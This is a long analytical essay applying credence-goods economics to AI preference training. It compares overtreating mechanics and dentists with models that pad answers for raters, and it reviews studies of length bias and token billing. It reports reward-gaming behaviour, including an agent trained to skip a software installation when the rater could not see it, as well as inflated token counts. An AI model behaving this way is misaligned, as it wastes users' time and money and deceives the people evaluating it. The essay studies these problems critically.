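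Afterwards the IT department at the researchers' university opened the computers and compared the work with the bills, so the researchers could separate the two kinds of fraud. Overtreatment accounted for about a third of the increase. It occurred only when the customer had mentioned insurance, and it quickly pushed the price above 200 euros. The other two thirds, about 40 euros, came from overcharging for working time. Shops billed insured customers for about half an hour more on average, although the repair takes 10 to 15 minutes. Three of the 61 shops claimed the computer was beyond repair, so some shops were incompetent even with a fault this simple.

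Economists use the term moral hazard for the carelessness of people who don't bear the cost of what they do. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, apply it to sellers who expect such carelessness and take advantage of it. They tested this with 400 taxi rides in Athens. All passengers said they didn't know the city and needed a receipt, and some added that their employer would reimburse them. Those who mentioned reimbursement were about 17% more likely to pay too much, but they didn't get more detours. One likely reason is that an employer refunds the fare but not the time, so a reimbursed passenger might still object to a detour while ignoring an invented surcharge.

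An expert could also do more for insured customers out of kindness, because those customers can afford it. Kerschbamer and Sutter cite an experiment by Lu (2014) in Chinese hospitals that tests this explanation. Doctors heard whether the patient was insured and whether he would buy the drugs from them or elsewhere. Doctors who stood to earn from the sale wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Those with nothing to gain treated both groups alike, so kindness can't explain the difference. But overtreatment doesn't require insurance. Swiss patients pay 85 to 90% of dental costs themselves, and more than a quarter of the dentists in Zurich still recommended fillings that the patient didn't need.

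### Are satisfied patients the overtreated ones?

Overtreated customers have no reason to complain, and some may be grateful for the extra attention. If so, satisfaction scores would be highest where experts do too much. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review of the research, summarises the best-known evidence for this, a 2012 study of American patients by Fenton and co-authors. The most satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department but more likely to be admitted to hospital. They also spent more on prescriptions and on health care overall, and more of them died.

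Satisfied patients may be getting too much treatment and suffering for it, but other explanations also fit these results. Seriously ill people spend more and die sooner, and they may come to value a doctor they see every week. Researchers can adjust for the illnesses in their data, but not for a decline that only the doctor has noticed. Satisfaction could also increase spending, since patients who like their doctor probably go more often and accept more of what she suggests. Most importantly, nobody established what care these patients needed, as the four dentists did in Zurich, so the high spending may not have been overtreatment.

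Illness does not easily explain why patients with higher health care spending are more satisfied. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* uses a national American survey of 10,157 adults from 2010 and 2011. Satisfaction was higher among people with higher spending and among people in better physical and mental health. Ill people usually cost more, so if they are also less satisfied, illness alone should make high spenders less satisfied. Something else must connect spending with satisfaction, and it could be unnecessary tests, easier access to good doctors, or another factor.

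Studies of hospitals suggest the opposite. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes research by Tsai and colleagues on major operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. Over 30 days, Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient at hospitals that patients rated highly. Most of the saving came from lower spending on care after discharge and from fewer readmissions. *Elements of patient satisfaction* also reports fewer readmissions where patients were satisfied with their care and discharge planning. A hospital that operates well and explains the aftercare can evidently please patients while saving money.

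However, the Medicare comparison includes only patients who had the operation. A hospital that replaces too many hips could still have low costs per operation, few readmissions and happy patients, and the patients with the healthiest hips might recover fastest. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that satisfying patients always costs more, but we can't tell from it whether the patients needed surgery. In a 2013 review of 61 studies on cost and quality, which the *Primer* also cites, 34% found that better care cost more, 30% found that it cost less, and 36% found no association.

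### Looking up the fault or the shop

Repair markets allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give every shop the same fault. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, examined two kinds of information that customers can find online, namely what is wrong with their computer and other people's opinions of the shop. They loosened the memory modules in identical laptops, which then showed a black screen and beeped. A technician only had to push the modules back in. A web page explaining the beeps lists a memory problem as the first possible cause and a main board problem, which costs far more to repair, as the second.

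The researchers emailed 119 shops in five German cities and varied what the customer said. Someone who didn't know which message the shop had received then dropped off the laptop. These were the average prices at the 117 shops that provided a service:

| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| Only that the laptop wouldn't start and beeped | €38 |
| That he suspected the memory (correct) | €45 |
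| To call him if the repair would cost more than €50 | €47 |
| That he suspected the main board (wrong) | €67, or €85 including one bill for €450 |
| To call him if the repair would cost more than €200 | €87 |

The correct guess and the low limit did not lower the price, and the small increases in those rows could be chance. The wrong guess and the high limit clearly raised it. Extra work is unlikely to explain the increase, because 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said a wrong guess would lengthen the repair hardly or not at all. Ten of the 46 shops given the wrong guess or the high limit claimed to have done work that the repair did not need, compared with 5 of 71 shops in the other groups. These claims may reflect either overtreatment or overcharging.

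A customer with a beeping laptop can't know which of the two possible causes is responsible. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that he loses on average by mentioning either, because a correct guess saves him nothing and a wrong one is expensive. A vague guess still lets the shop replace a memory module that works, and a wrong guess suggests to the shop how large a bill he would believe. Setting a price limit also gave little protection, since about a third of the shops given a limit of 50 euros charged more.

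A customer's knowledge can help when it is correct and the expert can't easily dispute it. Gottschalk and colleagues describe audits in Chinese hospitals, where students complained of flu-like symptoms. When the students showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, the share who got a prescription fell from 64% to 39%. Their knowledge applied to anyone with those symptoms, whereas a dentist can dispute online advice about a particular tooth because she has examined it herself. On half of his visits, the dental patient in Zurich said that he had uploaded his x-ray to a website where dentists give advice. He still received unnecessary recommendations on 27% of those visits, compared with 29% of the others.

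Reviews of the shop were more useful than guesses about the fault. In the second part of their experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with the same loose modules to the 58 repair shops in Berlin that had at least three online reviews. All the shops fixed the laptop. The better-rated half charged an average of 43 euros, and the other half charged 60.

Ratings predict prices, which is surprising because reviewers can't tell whether a repair was necessary. Two assistants independently coded the comments in roughly 3,000 reviews to find out what customers had judged. Unfriendly staff and failed repairs affected star ratings most, while comments on price mattered less. Shops that were rude or failed to fix computers also tended to charge too much for an easy repair, so a reviewer who noticed only the rudeness still gave later customers a useful warning about price.

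The experiment doesn't show that ratings made any shop more honest, because the researchers couldn't assign ratings at random. Kerschbamer and colleagues favour the explanation that owners charge fairly to protect a good rating, but honest people may also be friendlier and get better ratings for that reason. Either way, a customer who chooses a well-rated shop will probably pay less, provided the reviews are genuine. Yelp, a review website, recommends only the reviews its software considers reliable, which were 23% of those for the Berlin shops. Favourable reviews that Yelp recommended were associated with lower prices, while favourable reviews it did not recommend were associated with higher prices, as you would expect if dishonest shops write or buy their own praise.

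### When ratings discipline experts

Experts get lower ratings for what customers notice and dislike. Customers give a shop fewer stars after a failed repair, so ratings directly discourage undertreatment. Ratings discourage overtreatment only if customers dislike something that comes with it, such as a high bill or a rude technician. The Berlin market met this condition because customers there usually paid for their own repairs, and people don't enjoy having unnecessary work done on a laptop.

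A customer's own experience of an expert has the same limit. In the laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, some buyers could keep track of how particular sellers had treated them. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that this reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% when sellers were free to undertreat, but made no difference when sellers had to solve the problem. This is probably because every treatment then works, so buyers learn very little about a seller from past dealings.

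Customers can reward excess with high ratings when it feels like good service. On 27 of the 180 visits in Zurich, the dentist billed for diagnostic work that the case didn't require. These visits lasted 25 minutes on average, compared with less than 19 for the rest, and were more likely to end with an unnecessary recommendation. The researchers had no satisfaction scores, but a patient who values thoroughness would probably have rated these visits highly, much as someone rating an AI answer may mistake length for care. Insurance makes a high rating more likely because it spares the patient a large bill that might have annoyed him. The harm can also appear too late to affect the rating. An unnecessary filling raises the risk of further decay, but the patient will have posted his review before the decay appears.

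## How can raters who do not know what was needed train a model to do too much?

A patient's review of a dentist affects how many people book with her, but she decides whether to change how she works. A rater's choice between two AI answers has a more direct effect, because preference training adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen one. If raters can't tell how much was needed and tend to choose the fuller answer, the model will write fuller answers for everybody.

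Researchers have begun to apply the theory of credence goods to AI, but mainly to AI systems in markets. In Erlei's experiments, language models act as the experts who sell treatments. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) also examines them as customers, who focus on price levels and overlook the incentives that markups give sellers. Zhang, Li and Bao, in *AI as a Credence Good*, study competition between AI companies whose users can't fully verify the quality of a model. These studies don't cover training, and the closest analysis that does, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), doesn't use the economists' terms. The parallels in this table are therefore mostly inferences, except for the first, which Erlei draws for AI experts in a market.

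| Credence-goods market | Preference training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Language model | The model need not intend anything |
| Customer | Rater | The rater is often not the user |
| Minor and major treatment | Short and long answer, or fewer and more actions | A long answer may still not solve the problem |
| Price | Reward | The model can't set its own rewards |
| Cost of treatment | Compute (the computation an answer takes) and reading time | The reward may take no account of either |

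At a garage, the driver who accepts the repair also uses the car and pays the bill. In AI development, a rater chooses between answers, but a user the rater never meets reads the answers the trained model later gives, and that user or an employer pays for them. Raters have one advantage over drivers, because they see two answers to the same question, while a driver never sees the same car repaired both ways. But this helps only if raters can tell that the shorter answer was enough.

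An overtreating mechanic knows that the car needed only oil. Training can teach a model to do too much without this knowledge, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever led the model to write them. Similarly, in a town where no mechanic thinks about profit, a few might still fit new engines out of habit. If their garages earn more and open branches, overtreatment spreads even though nobody planned it.

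Experts who set their own prices have a reason to charge the same markup on every treatment, because customers can then trust them to treat honestly. A model can't set its own rewards. The reward model fixes them, much as an authority fixes medical fees, and nothing pushes them towards a level where short and long answers are rewarded equally.

### A reasonable preference for the longer answer

Even careful raters can favour excess. Suppose, for illustration, that a sufficient answer is worth 10 and an insufficient one is worth nothing. The long answer is always sufficient, but the effort of reading it subtracts 1 from its value. The short answer is sufficient in 80% of cases, and reading it subtracts nothing.

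| Rule for choosing | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Always long | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Long only when needed | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 | 9.8 |

Raters who can't tell the cases apart can follow only the first two rules, and they do better by always choosing the long answer. Compared with an informed choice, this loses an average of 0.8 per question, while always choosing the short answer loses 1.8. In general, the long answer is the better guess whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds the ratio of its reading cost to the value of a sufficient answer, which is 10% here.

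Suppose a model writes the long answer only for questions that need it. Its users would get the full 9.8. But when it gives a short answer, raters don't know that the answer is sufficient. They value it at 8 and the long alternative at 9, so the model loses the comparison on the 80% of questions where a short answer is enough.

The raters would prefer the short answer to the long one if they trusted the model to be brief only when a short answer is enough, because the short answer would then be worth 10 to them. A driver can get this kind of trust from a price list with equal markups. Raters usually see two answers without knowing which model wrote them or how it behaves on other questions, so they have little basis for that trust.

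The example also suggests that excess is unlikely when raters can judge what was needed or when the extra material takes a lot of effort to read. Anyone who asks for the capital of France knows that one word will do, so a rater has no reason to reward a page on French history. And if the effort of reading the long answer reduced its value by 3 instead of 1, always choosing it would yield 7, and uninformed raters would prefer the short one.

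Raters can be unsure what a model did as well as what was needed. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that has to install two pieces of software, Python and NumPy, while the rater sees only a log of the results. With default settings, NumPy installs without leaving a message, so the rater can't tell whether the agent installed it or skipped it. The agent can instead use a setting that prints a long log. The rater would prefer not to see this log, but it proves that the agent installed NumPy.

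Like the old engine part in the trunk, the long log is evidence that the work was done. With the same invented values, the installation is worth 10 and the long log reduces that by 1. If the rater thinks silence is as likely to mean success as a skipped step, silence is worth 5 to them and the long log is worth 9. They prefer the long log unless they are at least 90% sure that silence means success.

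Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent corrects the rater's underestimate of its work but makes the overall result worse by doing so. They compare it to a doctoral student who uses an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor to go over the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss the next steps. The student's account is accurate, but the advisor needed only 15 minutes of it.

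Less suspicious raters can lead to undertreatment instead of excess. In a small simulation by Lang and colleagues, a synthetic rater thought there was only a 10% chance that silence meant success, and training produced an agent that printed the long log. When the rater put the chance at 90%, the same training method produced an agent that didn't install NumPy at all.

Lang and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the behaviour that scores best with such raters is not the best behaviour, it must involve overjustification, make the raters overestimate the result more than the best behaviour would, or both. The proof assumes that what the model does fully determines what raters see, that raters choose according to their beliefs with some random error, and that developers have unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues concede that their assumption about how raters choose is unrealistic,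 but they consider it optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

### How training enlarges a small preference

The uninformed raters value the long answer at 9 and the short one at 8, but they won't choose the long one every time. If *k* measures how strongly differences in value affect the raters' choices, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that they choose the long answer as

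1 / (1 + e^−*k*(9 − 8)).

With *k* = 1 this is 73%. With *k* = 0.2, for raters who are tired or disagree with one another, it is only 55%. We can work out how this small majority affects training, assuming the answers differ only in length.

The developers first fit a reward model to the choices. The training procedure, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) set out in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, minimises the average of

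−log [1 / (1 + e^−(*r*chosen − *r*rejected))],

where *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer. This quantity is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, so the fitting widens the gap between the scores in favour of the answers that raters usually choose. With 55 choices for the long answer and 45 for the short one, the best fit is a gap of log(55/45), or about 0.2. Up to this point nothing has grown, because a gap of 0.2 predicts the same 55% that the raters produced.

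The reward model can, however, favour longer answers more than its raters do. In the test data of Zhao and colleagues, raters chose the longer answer in about 59% of the pairs whose answers differed in length, while a standard reward model, judging by its accuracy figures, chose it in about 64%. Some of the longer answers were no doubt better, so the percentages don't measure excess.

The larger change comes when developers use the scores to choose between answers. The simplest method is best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are long and that the program chooses from eight. It keeps a long answer whenever the eight include one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The program keeps the long answer whether its score is higher by 0.2 or by 20.

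Reinforcement learning has a similar effect in small steps, because each adjustment makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If half of the answers are long, the long ones score 0.1 above the average and the short ones 0.1 below it. After the adjustment, slightly more than half are long, which raises the average. Long answers still score above it while any short ones remain, so each round makes long answers more common. Raters who disagreed 45% of the time can therefore produce a model that almost never writes the short answer.

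Once every answer is long, the process can repeat with even longer answers if the reward model scores those higher. It may not keep doing so indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues found that their reward model's scores rose steadily with length among short answers, but more slowly among medium ones.

Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. In direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts the model to raters' choices without a separate reward model, a number β sets this limit. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(gap/β). For a model that starts with equal numbers of long and short answers, a gap of 0.2 has these effects:

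| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. At lower values it exaggerates the split, because it can move further towards whatever the raters slightly preferred. A low β helps the model learn preferences worth learning, such as the one for correct answers, but it also strengthens a preference for padding in the same way.

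### When excess pays in training

A mechanic overtreats when the major treatment adds more to the bill than to her costs. The equivalent condition in training is that excess wins when its gain in score exceeds the cost that training charges for it:

*r*long − *r*short > charge for the long answer − charge for the short answer.

The charge is the amount the developers subtract from the reward because an answer is long or took many steps. A long answer also uses more electricity and more of the reader's time, but this extra use influences the model only if the developers include it in the reward.

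Training rewards often include no penalty for extra work. A mechanic in the same position would get her engines free, so she would have a reason to fit one whenever it paid even slightly more than a repair. Likewise, a reward gap of 0.2, or even 0.02, is enough to favour a model's long answer over its short one. A reward based only on the outcome neither encourages nor discourages extra steps.

Zhao and colleagues mention a method that penalizes length by subtracting a constant times the length of the answer from its score. If the long answer has 100 extra words and scores 0.2 higher, a penalty of 0.001 per word reduces its lead to 0.1, and it still wins. At 0.003 per word, it loses by 0.1. The same penalty applies to the 20% of questions that need the long answer. Uninformed raters give the long answer the same lead on those questions, so the higher penalty would replace overtreatment with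 undertreatment.

The limit set by β penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, not for writing at length. It therefore discourages padding only if the model rarely padded before. A model that learned from thousands of wordy web pages can pad its answers and stay close to its starting point.

### Who pays for the extra

Raters influence how much the model writes, but they don't pay for what it writes later. They resemble insured patients in this way but have even less at stake, because an insured patient at least undergoes the treatment. If an agent makes three unrequested changes to a company's software, the rater can approve them and move on, but someone at the company has to maintain them.

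Raters normally lose only reading time on a long answer, and they can reduce that loss by skimming. If a rater loses 0.25 by skimming the long answer, the rater should prefer it whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 2.5%, although users who have to read it properly would want a chance of at least 10%. An LLM judge loses no working time by reading. Unless its instructions count length against an answer, even a tiny chance that the extra material is needed can justify choosing the long one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on AI feedback as replacing the human's choice probability with an AI's, so a bias in the judge affects training in the same way as a bias in human raters.

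Excess output takes users' time and costs some of them money. Many providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, charge by the token. A token is a small chunk of text, often a piece of a word. The bill usually includes the tokens a model produces while reasoning towards an answer, even if the user never sees them.

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show that this gives providers a reason to use too much computation. In their example, a provider can answer a set of questions, such as medical diagnoses, with little or a lot of computation. It charges 25% more than its costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The example works out as follows:

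| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| User's benefit after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Total | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The provider chooses high compute because the markup is larger, just as the mechanic prefers to fit an engine. The user would be better off with low compute but stays because the only competitor offers him even less. The extra computation raises accuracy by 20 points, so this isn't pure overtreatment. But that gain is worth 40 cents to the user and costs 75 cents to produce, and low compute was already enough for most of the questions.

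Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated markets in which small models competed to answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They found these markets up to 19% inefficient, by a measure that compares the best achievable total with the total the market reaches. They took token prices from a public list but assumed the 25% markup and the value of a correct answer. In their model, competition limited how much computation the leading provider could add, because its offer had to remain better than the best its rivals could make.

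A user can't easily tell whether he is in this position. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, point out that users typically can't verify that the computation on their bill was necessary. Users also don't know what a token costs the provider, so they can't compare markups. Li and Ouyang (2016), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, modelled experts whose costs are also private, and found that even liability and verifiability together don't produce an efficient outcome.

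Users may not even know the price of an agent's work in advance. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) reports that agents can't predict their own token costs. Agents run up such large bills partly because they re-read everything so far before each new action. If an unnecessary search in the first step of a 20-step task returns 2,000 tokens, the agent reads them again in each of the remaining 19 steps, which adds 38,000 tokens to the bill before any discount for repeated text.

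### Overcharging by the token, and flat fees

Per-token prices also make a different fraud possible. According to *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), they give providers a financial incentive to misreport how many tokens a model used. The same text can consist of different numbers of tokens, so "Damascus" can be a single token or the four tokens "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". If the model produced the word as one token, the provider could bill for four, and the user couldn't prove that the bill was wrong because the word looks the same either way.

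This is overcharging rather than overtreatment, because the model did no extra work and the user has nothing extra to read. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* proposes charging by the character, which removes the gain from splitting "Damascus" into four tokens. But a provider that charges by the character still earns more from a padded answer than from a concise one, so this pricing does not remove the incentive to overtreat.

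The theory also predicts that a dishonest provider would rather bill for hidden reasoning tokens it never produced than generate unnecessary ones. Like the mechanic whose work the driver couldn't see, it has no reason to spend money on work it can bill for without doing. Generating unnecessary tokens becomes the more profitable fraud only if customers or auditors can check the token count.

Flat subscriptions reverse the incentive to overtreat. The essay *An Old Problem in New Clothes* observes that the customer pays a fixed price while the provider's costs vary with the number of tokens. Suppose the user in the medical example pays a flat fee that works out at $1.25 per question. The provider keeps $1.00 with low compute and $0.25 with high compute. It earns more by doing less, so the user has to worry about undertreatment instead.

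Several companies sell the same model both by subscription and by the token, so billing alone is unlikely to explain padded answers. If it did, subscribers should get noticeably shorter answers than customers who pay by the token. Preference training would make answers long for both groups, because the raters' choices are the same however the user pays. Billing could still matter indirectly, since a company that earns money on every token has less reason to penalize length in its training reward. That is a conjecture about motives, and a company with many subscribers would have more reason to penalize length.

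## Do raters prefer longer answers when the extra length adds nothing?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based on length alone improved language models about as much as a reward learned from preferences. They trained small models on three sets of preferences: human raters' choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and preferences generated by a program for conversations. Ordinary preference training made answers longer in all three settings. For the general questions, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

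To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, researchers compared the reward scores of answers that were about equally long. Only 2% of the gain remained for general questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that takes no account of an answer's content:

1 − |length / target length − 1|.

Their target for general questions was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, even if it was nonsense. As a further comparison, they took the untrained model and simply kept the longest of eight answers. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the untrained model:

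| | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Language models rather than people judged the answers, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favour length. Length also can't fully explain the results. For general questions, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on the length formula won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this model couldn't just repeat itself, because training also penalised it for moving too far from its starting point. It may have had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

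Later studies have tested human raters as well as models, and some have tried to change an answer's length without changing its quality.

### Lawyers and clinicians

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a warrant agreement to favour the client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the texts and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth and precision. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the text meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that text was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and an excellent text was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers could have been responding to quality, length or both.

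Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent text and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which now exceeded the excellent text by as many words as it had previously fallen short. If the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, for example, the new version had about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of their earlier pairs again in this form. The excellent texts won this often:

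| Pair | Number of pairs | Excellent text longer | Excellent text shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent texts won 43.7% of the time. That is closer to the about 30% expected if the lawyers had considered only length than to the about 70% expected if they had ignored it.

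Yang and colleagues also estimate how much of the original preference could be due to length, assuming that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it. The excellent texts originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than an even split, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 12 lawyers, and the true share could plausibly be between 44% and 94%.

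They warn that even this share does not measure bias, because a model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add analysis that a client would want. The longer version might then deserve to win more often, even though its instructions still called for weaker work.

Checklist scores from the same experiment suggest that much of the extra length was unnecessary. On alternate tasks, the lawyers scored each text against a checklist that other legal experts had written for that task. The text of higher intended quality scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The two texts received the same number of points on about three quarters of the checklist items. The longer texts covered only a little more of what the checklists required, although they may have been better in ways the checklists didn't cover.

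The lawyers also compared texts quickly. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, while scoring a single text against a checklist took 4.7 minutes. In half of the pairs, one text was longer by about 600 words or more, so the lawyers must often have skimmed, even though each text appeared in two comparisons. Yang and colleagues mention that favouring the longer text may have been one of their time-saving shortcuts.

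The size of the difference in length had little effect on the lawyers' choices. They chose the text of higher intended quality 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% of the time when it was at least 962 words. They may have noticed which text was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was. If so, training a model on their choices would reward it for writing slightly more than its competitors, however long the answers already were.

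Clinicians also tended to choose longer answers in *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy, and long answers failed on these criteria about twice as often as short ones. Harder cases may explain some of those failures, because models also failed more often when the case description was long.

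The clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less safe. Among 5,168 comparisons with complete data, they rated the preferred answer lower for harmlessness in 4.0% and lower for accuracy in 2.1%. Equal ratings were much more common. In 19.8% of the comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria, so the clinicians must have chosen it for some other reason.

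Length may help explain the clinicians' choices, but Elhassan and colleagues did not isolate its effect. They predicted the choices from two sets of features and measured the fit on a scale where 0 means the features don't help at all. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. All the features combined scored only 0.731, so the two sets must overlap considerably. Answers that seemed clear and complete were often accurate too. Doctors also need answers to be clear and complete, so the 0.588 reflects much more than a preference for padding.

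In some human preference data, the answers raters chose and those they rejected differ little in average length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, an older public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 160,000 training pairs. The chosen answers were on average only 16 characters longer, or about three words.

The raters may have cared about length despite this small average. Most pairs in HH-RLHF contain answers of similar length, so raters seldom had the chance to choose a much longer one. The dataset also includes harmful requests, where a brief refusal may be the better answer, and these could offset a preference for longer answers elsewhere. Even a slight preference can matter, because training can enlarge it.

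### The same answer at two lengths

Researchers can test padding more directly by lengthening a single answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took 100 one-sentence questions that people had asked chatbots. They told the model GPT-4o to make an answer to each question longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, so neither text in the pair had the advantage of being the original. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

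The people chose the longer version in 33.7% of cases, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. Unlike the lawyers, these readers mostly disliked the extra length, but they often disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the pairs that had a majority.

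The rewriting was also imperfect. In a sample pair, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health and reduces stress. The long version recommends jogging for at least 30 minutes a day and refers to "notable reductions in cortisol levels". It adds details as well as words, and its style is worse, so readers who chose the short version may have been objecting to the long one's style.

The researchers used the same method to test lists and technical jargon. Reward models scored the version with a list higher in about nine out of ten pairs, and people preferred it about as often, so the reward models had not exaggerated this preference. However, people chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%.

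The reward models may have learned to favor jargon from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Outside an experiment, technical terms often come with expert content, so raters may have been choosing the content. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward the terms themselves, and will then score a jargon-filled answer above a plain version with the same information.

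### Reward models that penalise length

Newer reward models do not all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school-level maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. The wrong and concise answers averaged a little under 200 words, and the verbose ones averaged 477. A reward model unaffected by length should score the concise and verbose correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

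All five models failed this test, but not in the same direction. An older model did no better than chance at telling concise correct answers from wrong ones, but usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones when the correct answers were verbose. It had evidently learned to reward length much more than correct arithmetic.

Several newer models were less likely to identify a correct answer when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a shorter, wrong answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce a bias against length.

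A reward model of this kind could train a language model to leave out things that the user needs. But penalising a 477-word answer to a school maths problem isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people would also prefer a correct answer of 170 words. The penalty is clearly wrong in this experiment only because the shorter answer was incorrect.

The effect of extra words also depends on what they express. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the beginning of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A few words of doubt can therefore lower an answer's score more than they would if only length mattered. Unlike a second summary, a warning that an answer may be wrong is often worth reading, so this penalty is bad for users.

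### LLM judges

When GPT-4 judged answers to maths questions in a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee, it tended to prefer a long answer to a short one even if the long one was wrong and the short one was right. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The questions already contained their own answers, but language models still produced long calculations and often introduced errors.

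Another 2024 study reviewed by Borisov and colleagues, by Hu and co-authors, offers a more favourable explanation, which is that longer answers succeed mainly because they contain more information. That may be why judges choose them, but it doesn't show that the reader needed the information. For example, adding the history of the egg timer to an answer about how long to boil an egg makes it more informative, but the reader only needs the cooking time.

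Bharadwaj and colleagues ran three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on their rewritten pairs. The judges disagreed with people most on two features, length and vagueness. In the vagueness pairs, the rewritten answer touched on many topics without explaining any. The instructions were only to choose the better response and did not mention length.

The same model can favour longer texts in a simple comparison but give them little or no advantage when its instructions penalise excess. In the legal experiment, Yang and colleagues had the newer model GPT-5.4 compare the same kinds of texts as the lawyers had. It preferred the excellent text to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, but the excellent texts were almost always longer, so we can't tell whether it was responding to quality or length. They also had GPT-5.4 apply the checklists, which deduct points for irrelevant or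 invented material. Texts of higher intended quality earned more points for required content, but the deductions offset this gain.

### How much chatbots over-answer simple requests

Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, to measure how much chatbots write when very little is needed. Its 304 prompts consist of 60 unclear inputs, such as "fix this" or a row of dots; 126 factual questions with short answers; and 118 requests for a single line of code.

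For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. For example, the minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell". For an unclear input, it is usually a brief request to clarify. They shortened each reply until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. When reviewers repeatedly disagreed about what was sufficient, they rewrote or removed the prompt.

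A model's excess on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the minimal answer, or zero if it writes fewer. Borisov and colleagues take the median for each kind of prompt and average the three medians to get an overall score. They tested 76 models, including the main commercial ones available at the end of 2025. These four were among the ten briefest:

| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code | Overall score |
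|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
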